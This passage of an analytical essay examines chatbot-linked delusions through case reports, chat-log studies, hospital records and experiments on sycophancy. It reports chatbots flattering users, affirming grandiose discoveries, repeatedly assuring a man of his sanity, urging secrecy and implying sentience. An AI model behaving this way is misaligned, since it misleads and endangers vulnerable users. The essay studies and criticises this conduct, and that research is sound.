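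The logs support this conclusion only for the content of the delusion. They can't show that she would have stayed well if she had spent the same night awake without the chatbot, and she was already asking about an AI version of her brother when she started using it. The relapse doesn't settle the matter either. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists the case as a relapse after Ms. A came off antipsychotics and returned to the chatbot. But she had also restarted the stimulant and was short of sleep again, so any of these changes could have been responsible.

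The weakest argument against a causal role is Pierre and colleagues' suggestion that if chatbots merely reinforce or worsen beliefs that people already have, their role might be "more coincidental than causal". Worsening a belief is itself an effect. If the replies helped turn a bereaved woman's half-serious hope into a certainty, they changed her conviction, which is one of Pierre's dimensions of belief. His term "AI-exacerbated" also implies causation.

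Ms. A doesn't fit neatly under either of Pierre's causal labels. She had psychiatric disorders before she used a chatbot, which counts against calling her psychosis "induced", but she had no existing psychosis for the chatbot to exacerbate. The case report describes her psychosis as "new-onset", a term that doesn't specify the cause. Her case also illustrates one of Pierre's warning signs, immersion, better than the other, deification. She was certainly immersed, but nothing in the case report shows her treating ChatGPT as a god, and she named it after a servant. The evidence for deification comes from the studies of trust and from Pierre's impression of other cases.

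### The user or the product?

Pierre and colleagues suggest that users could protect themselves by getting enough sleep, taking "digital detoxes" and learning more about AI. They also call for regulation and safer products. In a 2026 letter to the journal, Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University accepted much of their account of how chatbots encourage delusions but argued that the emphasis on AI literacy shifts responsibility from the companies to users.

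Jutla argues that the deification of chatbots is a predictable result of how companies design and market them, not a misunderstanding by users. Companies chose a conversational text interface despite decades of research showing how strongly it suggests a mind on the other side, even to people who know better. They sell the product as "AI", which people associate with film and television characters such as Data from *Star Trek*, and their logos use mystical imagery such as mandalas and stars. Their chief executives promise PhD-level or Nobel-level expertise. The companies profit because users who trust a chatbot as an oracle will keep paying for it. Jutla compares this to commercial gambling, where the industry steered research and policy toward the behavior of individual gamblers and away from its own practices.

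Ms. A's case is good evidence for Jutla's view. Pierre and colleagues cite research linking low AI literacy to a tendency to see AI as magical, but their own patient knew far more about language models than most people do. More education probably wouldn't have helped her on her second night without sleep. Marketing can't be the whole explanation either, because almost everyone sees the same logos and promises, but few people become deluded.

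Pierre and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. Pierre summarizes the case in a video, and the journal's undated description of it again mentions moderation and AI literacy. But he had already told Yang and Young that makers and consumers share responsibility, as with any product, and that companies should consider warning labels. He also pointed out that users complained when OpenAI tried to release a less sycophantic version of ChatGPT. This complicates Jutla's argument a little, since some of the demand for flattery comes from customers.

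Like Jutla, Augustin and colleagues start from the product, but they look at the chatbot's output rather than its marketing. They propose an "amplification spiral", a name they take from people who have been through such episodes, in which three features of chatbots combine: sycophancy, linguistic alignment and hyperpersonalized generation. Linguistic alignment means that a chatbot mirrors the user's vocabulary and sentence structure. In one study they cite, 16 language models completed existing dialogues and adapted to the other speaker's style, which probably increases trust. Hyperpersonalized generation is the production of new content from the user's ideas and history. A chatbot can go on indefinitely, whereas a human listener would eventually get tired or annoyed.

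Ms. A's first conversation seems to contain all three features, although Augustin and colleagues don't analyze her logs in this way. She asked for magical realism, and ChatGPT described a door that opened to the right rhythm. When she typed in details about her brother, it gave her a list of his digital footprints. It also assured her that she wasn't crazy. Pierre's phrase "confirmation bias on steroids" covers both agreeing and elaborating, but the distinction is useful here. The list gave Ms. A something new to interpret, which agreement alone would not have done.

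The spiral is still a hypothesis. There is evidence for each feature separately, but Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that the features combine to produce delusions, and that no reported case has established causation. They suspect that sycophancy may matter most. They also accept that the spiral can't explain why only a minority of users are affected, so they point to users' vulnerabilities, including several from Pierre's case report. The two accounts are therefore largely compatible, and Pierre and Augustin's group both recommend that clinicians ask about or address how patients use chatbots.

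### Users who are not psychotic

Pierre's earlier work was largely about people who hold strange beliefs without being ill. His framework could also explain beliefs formed with chatbots as delusion-like beliefs that healthy people reach through ordinary biases, but he has said much less about this than it would allow.

Pierre and colleagues use the term "delusion-like beliefs" three times in discussing Ms. A's case. They first list delusion-like beliefs about mysticism, the paranormal or the supernatural among the traits that might predispose a user to psychosis. They then say that a chatbot might reinforce such beliefs. Finally, they suggest that chatbots could provoke "full-blown delusions" in people with a propensity for delusion-like beliefs. In all three places, the belief or propensity precedes the chatbot's effect. They never use the term for a new belief that someone forms with a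 chatbot and that falls short of a delusion. Ms. A was psychotic, so her case isn't an example of such a belief either.

Pierre's own account of healthy users is therefore limited. He thinks people with no significant psychiatric history can become psychotic, and identifies sycophancy, confirmation bias, immersion and deification as likely reasons. The further claim that many users who form grandiose beliefs with a chatbot's help are not psychotic is an inference from his work on conspiracy theories and religion.

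Augustin and colleagues come closer to making that claim. They borrow a distinction between chatbots as "amplifiers", which worsen an existing illness, and as "catalysts", which bring on new delusional or delusion-like beliefs in previously healthy people. They consider theories of schizophrenia to be of limited relevance to the second group. They think conspiracy belief is a better comparison, as is the way cults and other groups capture their members, where social influence and confirmation bias operate and nobody dissents. This is close to Pierre's explanation of conspiracy belief, although they offer it as a hypothesis.

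Pierre's framework also needs some changes to apply to chatbots. His model of conspiracy belief begins with epistemic mistrust, but the case report doesn't mention mistrust of authorities. Deification, in contrast, means trusting a single source too much. The two could be connected if people who distrust doctors and officials are more willing to trust a chatbot, but Pierre has not argued this.

Pierre treats sharing as a sign that a belief is not a delusion, but this is harder to apply to chatbots because a sycophantic one could agree with the would-be Messiah of his example within minutes. Augustin and colleagues reject a literal comparison with *folie à deux* because a chatbot has no beliefs of its own. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's agreement alone does not make a man's belief shared.

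## Do the cases and studies fit his account?

Pierre does not appear to have applied his guidelines to beliefs that people form with chatbots. The guidelines give mixed results if, for example, a chatbot has convinced a man that he has made a world-changing discovery. The belief is about him and nobody else holds it, which points to a delusion. But ​he learned it from an outside source of misinformation and can show anyone the transcript, as would be expected of a delusion-like belief.

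These clues used to agree more often because of how misinformation spreads. People make websites and videos for an audience, so a belief someone picks up from one is usually about the world, and others in the audience can share it. A chatbot can generate false claims about one user, for that user alone. The nearest older parallel may be a fortune-teller who persuades a client that she is destined for greatness. Most people would call the client gullible rather than ill, which is a reason to treat the chatbot user's belief as delusion-like. But the chatbot user supplies much of the material himself, so his belief comes only partly from an outside source.

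Pierre gives no rule for which clue should count for more. Two cases from 2025 suggest that self-reference, the most useful of his guidelines for conspiracy theories, is less useful for beliefs formed with chatbots.

### Two men with no history of mental illness

In August 2026, psychiatrists in Denmark reported on a man in his twenties who became manic and delusional over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. He used no drugs, and his smartwatch showed that he generally slept about eight hours a night. He was under strain, however, because he was finishing a master's thesis, a close relative was dying, and both his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill.

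He had used ChatGPT for mundane tasks before he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer made him feel that ChatGPT knew him. He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged these ideas, connected them to the news and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him. He spent two days roaming the grounds of parliament and contacted several politicians, who he thought were asking for his help through the media. His family took him to a psychiatric emergency department, and the hospital detained him when he tried to leave. He went home on the fifth day and never took the antipsychotic drug his doctors prescribed. Three weeks later his delusions had gone, and after seven months he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

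Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto, also had no history of mental illness. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from August 2025, draws on his entire chat history. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over three weeks he talked to it for 300 hours and came to believe he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments and power a levitation machine. He tried to warn the US National Security Agency and others. When no expert confirmed the discovery, he described it to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near zero. He then confronted ChatGPT and gave up the belief after it eventually conceded.

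The Danish man's and Brooks's beliefs were both grandiose and self-referential, so self-reference can't distinguish them. Pierre's question about evidence distinguishes them better. The Danish man felt that politicians were addressing him through the news and sensed that something major was about to happen on the stock market. Pierre associates odd experiences like these with delusions. Brooks had formulas, computer programs and a simulation that, according to ChatGPT, had cracked the encryption. These were worthless, but he hadn't finished high school and couldn't tell.

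Brooks was also less certain. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. This fits poorly with Pierre's emphasis on confirmation bias, because Brooks kept looking for contrary evidence. His mistake was to trust the chatbot that had produced the story, which is closer to what Pierre calls deification. His belief was also partly shared, since his best friend of 20 years and several others got caught up in it.

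Brooks's belief therefore looks delusion-like on evidence, doubt and sharing, but the professionals who considered his case disagreed about whether he was psychotic. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the conversation, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks had been skipping meals, sleeping too little and using more cannabis, which can cause psychosis. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan was judging from a transcript, and the therapist first saw Brooks in July, after the belief had collapsed.

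Gemini had identified Brooks's story as false when he presented all of it in his first message. But when the reporters gave excerpts from the middle of his ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both responded with encouragement much like ChatGPT's. Gemini's answer to Brooks therefore doesn't show that it was a safer product.

### Nineteen chat histories

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger set of conversations, from 19 users who had reported psychological harm or whose relatives had reported it. The researchers found some of them through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and others through the Human Line Project, a support organization. They excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so delusions appear in all 19 cases because of how the cases were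 selected.

They defined 28 features a message could have, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, check 391,562 messages for each one. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. The human raters agreed with one another only slightly better, with a kappa of 0.61.

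Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages. Chatbot messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation 37.5 percent of the time, and implied that the chatbot was sentient 21.2 percent of the time. Averaged across users, more than 70 percent of chatbot messages were sycophantic, but the researchers defined sycophancy broadly enough to include summarizing what the user had just said. The study had no comparison group of users who came to no harm, so it can't show whether these rates are unusual.

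The beliefs varied more than the word "grandiose" suggests. Nine logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine contained discussions of AI sentience. A belief that chatbots are conscious is about the world, and other people share it. But as Moore explains in Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), some users thought they had found "a uniquely conscious chatbot", which would make the user special too. Pierre drew the same distinction between Breivik's politics and his private claims.

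The logs support Pierre's warning signs more than Ms. A's case did. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and all discussed awakening, consciousness, superintelligence or similar themes with it. Some exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Affection may have kept users talking, or the most absorbed users may have been the most likely to become affectionate.

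Moore and colleagues attribute 81 percent of the conversations to GPT-4o and 11.8 percent to GPT-5, although they could not identify the model for nine of the users. They also had no official diagnoses for the users, so they could not determine from the logs how many of the 19 were psychotic.

### What hospital records can count

After seeing more patients with delusions related to AI, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched the center's records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT". Their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes the 73 patients left after they discarded records that weren't about AI or in which the primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the notes and classified 28 patients as having AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked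 to chatbot use. Another 17 had used AI in neutral ways, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot.

The final version appeared in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the 28 cases were 0.013 percent of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care at the center during the period. Of the 28, 61 percent were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 percent of patients who had delusions about AI but no documented use of it. The chatbot worsened existing symptoms in 64 percent of the cases and was the object of the delusion in 21 percent. It rarely brought on new symptoms.

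This agrees with Pierre's impression that chatbots exacerbate psychosis much more often than they induce it. A first episode can be under way before the person turns to a chatbot, so the figure of 61 percent need not contradict him. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and that patients are "hungry for answers". Pierre describes conspiracy believers in almost the same words, but Sheffield's patients, like targeted individuals, start from strange experiences rather than mistrust.

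Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy, but chatbots also had many more users by then.

The figure of 0.013 percent is a share of people who were already receiving mental health care, so it doesn't estimate the risk to ordinary users. The researchers also counted only patients with a diagnosis of psychosis. Brooks, whose therapist thought he wasn't psychotic, would not have been counted. Healthy users who believe for a month that they have made a great discovery, then recover without seeing a doctor, leave no record. Pierre's idea of a delusion-like belief would apply best to these people.

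Records can miss psychotic patients too. The Danish man told the emergency department that some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about this. His psychiatrist read the chat log only months later, after he had contacted a journalist. The log made it much clearer how grandiose his delusions were and helped settle the diagnosis of mania.

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news coverage, but he says in an article from Harvard (2026) that it never came. This is some evidence against an epidemic of psychosis, but it is little help in estimating how many people hold delusion-like beliefs.

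### The problem of hidden vulnerability

The Danish psychiatrists think ChatGPT may have had a causal role in their patient's illness, and the patient is sure he would not have become ill without it. Pierre's co-author Karthik Sarma doubts that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability. He also suggests in UCSF Magazine that some people might have had an episode anyway, and that using a chatbot made it worse or happen earlier.

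The Danish case looks like a counterexample, but it can't settle the question because doctors can't observe vulnerability directly. They infer it from signs such as family history, previous episodes and drug use, and a person can have none of these and still be vulnerable. Mania often first appears in early adulthood, so a first episode in a man in his twenties is not surprising in itself. A second episode without a chatbot would suggest that he had been vulnerable all along, and seven months of good health is too short to rule one out.

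Sarma's claim could also become true by definition. If doctors conclude that anyone who becomes psychotic must have been vulnerable, no case could count against it. Counting stress as a vulnerability makes that conclusion easier to reach, since stress can contribute to psychosis and most people are under stress at some time. Sarma avoids this problem by leaving the question open.

A better test would record people's risk factors before they began using chatbots heavily. Researchers could then see whether low-risk users became psychotic more often than similar people who used chatbots little or not at all. Because psychosis is uncommon, they would have to follow a very large number. Sarma's group is comparing patients' chat logs with what it knows about their mental health. But it is recruiting from UCSF's psychiatric clinics, so its study will also leave out healthy users who never seek care.

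### Experiments on ordinary users

Experiments can reduce this problem by randomly assigning people to different chatbots, which should spread any hidden vulnerability evenly among the groups. Researchers can't ethically try to make participants psychotic, so they measure smaller changes in belief.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two". Participants told their guess to a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, which gave them another sequence. With the chatbot's default behavior, 5.9 percent found the rule by the third round, yet average confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale (a small effect, d = 0.24). In a group that saw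 random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent found the rule and average confidence fell by 56.8 points.

Batista and Griffiths propose an explanation that doesn't require confirmation bias. Under Bayes' rule, a rational person who sees new data *d* multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis *h* by p(*d* | *h*), the probability of seeing that data if *h* were true, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This leads toward the truth if the data are a fair sample of the world. But an agreeable chatbot chooses examples that fit the user's current guess, *h\**, so the data come from p(*d* | *h\**) instead. For example, someone who guesses "up by two" when the rule is "even numbers" might be shown 8-10-12. Both rules allow this sequence, but it is more probable under "up by two" because far fewer sequences fit that rule. The example therefore makes the wrong guess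 look better. Even a perfectly rational user would become more confident if they took the examples for a fair sample. This may explain Brooks's case better than confirmation bias does.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a more reassuring result. They asked 1,510 American adults to make decisions about matters such as investments, gifts and public policy, some of them after a conversation of up to four minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. On average, 62 percent of the considerations the chatbot raised supported the participant's initial leaning. Even so, the conversations narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Participants became more certain of their choices, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. They also became more accurate on the questions with a correct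 answer, so some of the extra certainty was justified. A version instructed to be more sycophantic raised certainty further and moderated choices less, but it did not make choices significantly more extreme than they were without a chatbot.

The chatbots in the second experiment raised points that participants had overlooked, whereas the default chatbot in the number game mostly gave people examples that fitted their guesses. Brooks's conversations were more like the number game, because he proposed ideas and ChatGPT elaborated on them.

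*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring grandiosity, in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. According to Batista and Griffiths, brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and "better than average". Conlon and Schwardmann add that the standard models in that study had no effect on political attitudes, while models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the reverse sometimes did. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility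 and repair the relationship. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

Chatbots can also raise or lower belief in conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each of whom named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised average belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when told to argue for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 points when told to argue against it. The standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9.

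One participant was 49 percent confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior, 99 percent confident after GPT-4o argued for the theory, and 10 percent confident after a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims. Corrections also reversed the average increase in belief, leaving people slightly more skeptical than they had been at the start. These beliefs were therefore not delusions, however certain some participants briefly became. A single rating of conviction, such as Pierre's scales provide, would not have shown this. Clinicians would also need to see how a person responds to contrary evidence from outside the conversation, like the evidence Gemini gave Brooks.

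The conspiracy experiments support the misinformation component of Pierre's model. They don't test the mistrust component, because the researchers chose participants only for their uncertainty about a theory. They also don't test sycophancy, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade.

The model and its instructions also matter. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the average rise in conspiracy belief shrank to 4.6 points, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, whose corresponding author, Amandeep Jutla, had criticized Pierre's emphasis on AI literacy, reports a test of three versions of ChatGPT. All three had high rates of inappropriate or only partly appropriate responses, although GPT-5 did better than the free product. 404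 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes another test, in which Grok and Gemini encouraged a simulated user's delusions while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model were more restrained. Both tests measured the chatbots' replies rather than anyone's beliefs. Most of the Vanderbilt cases date from after GPT-4o's release and most of the Stanford conversations were with that model, so neither study can show whether more careful replies have led fewer users to form such beliefs.
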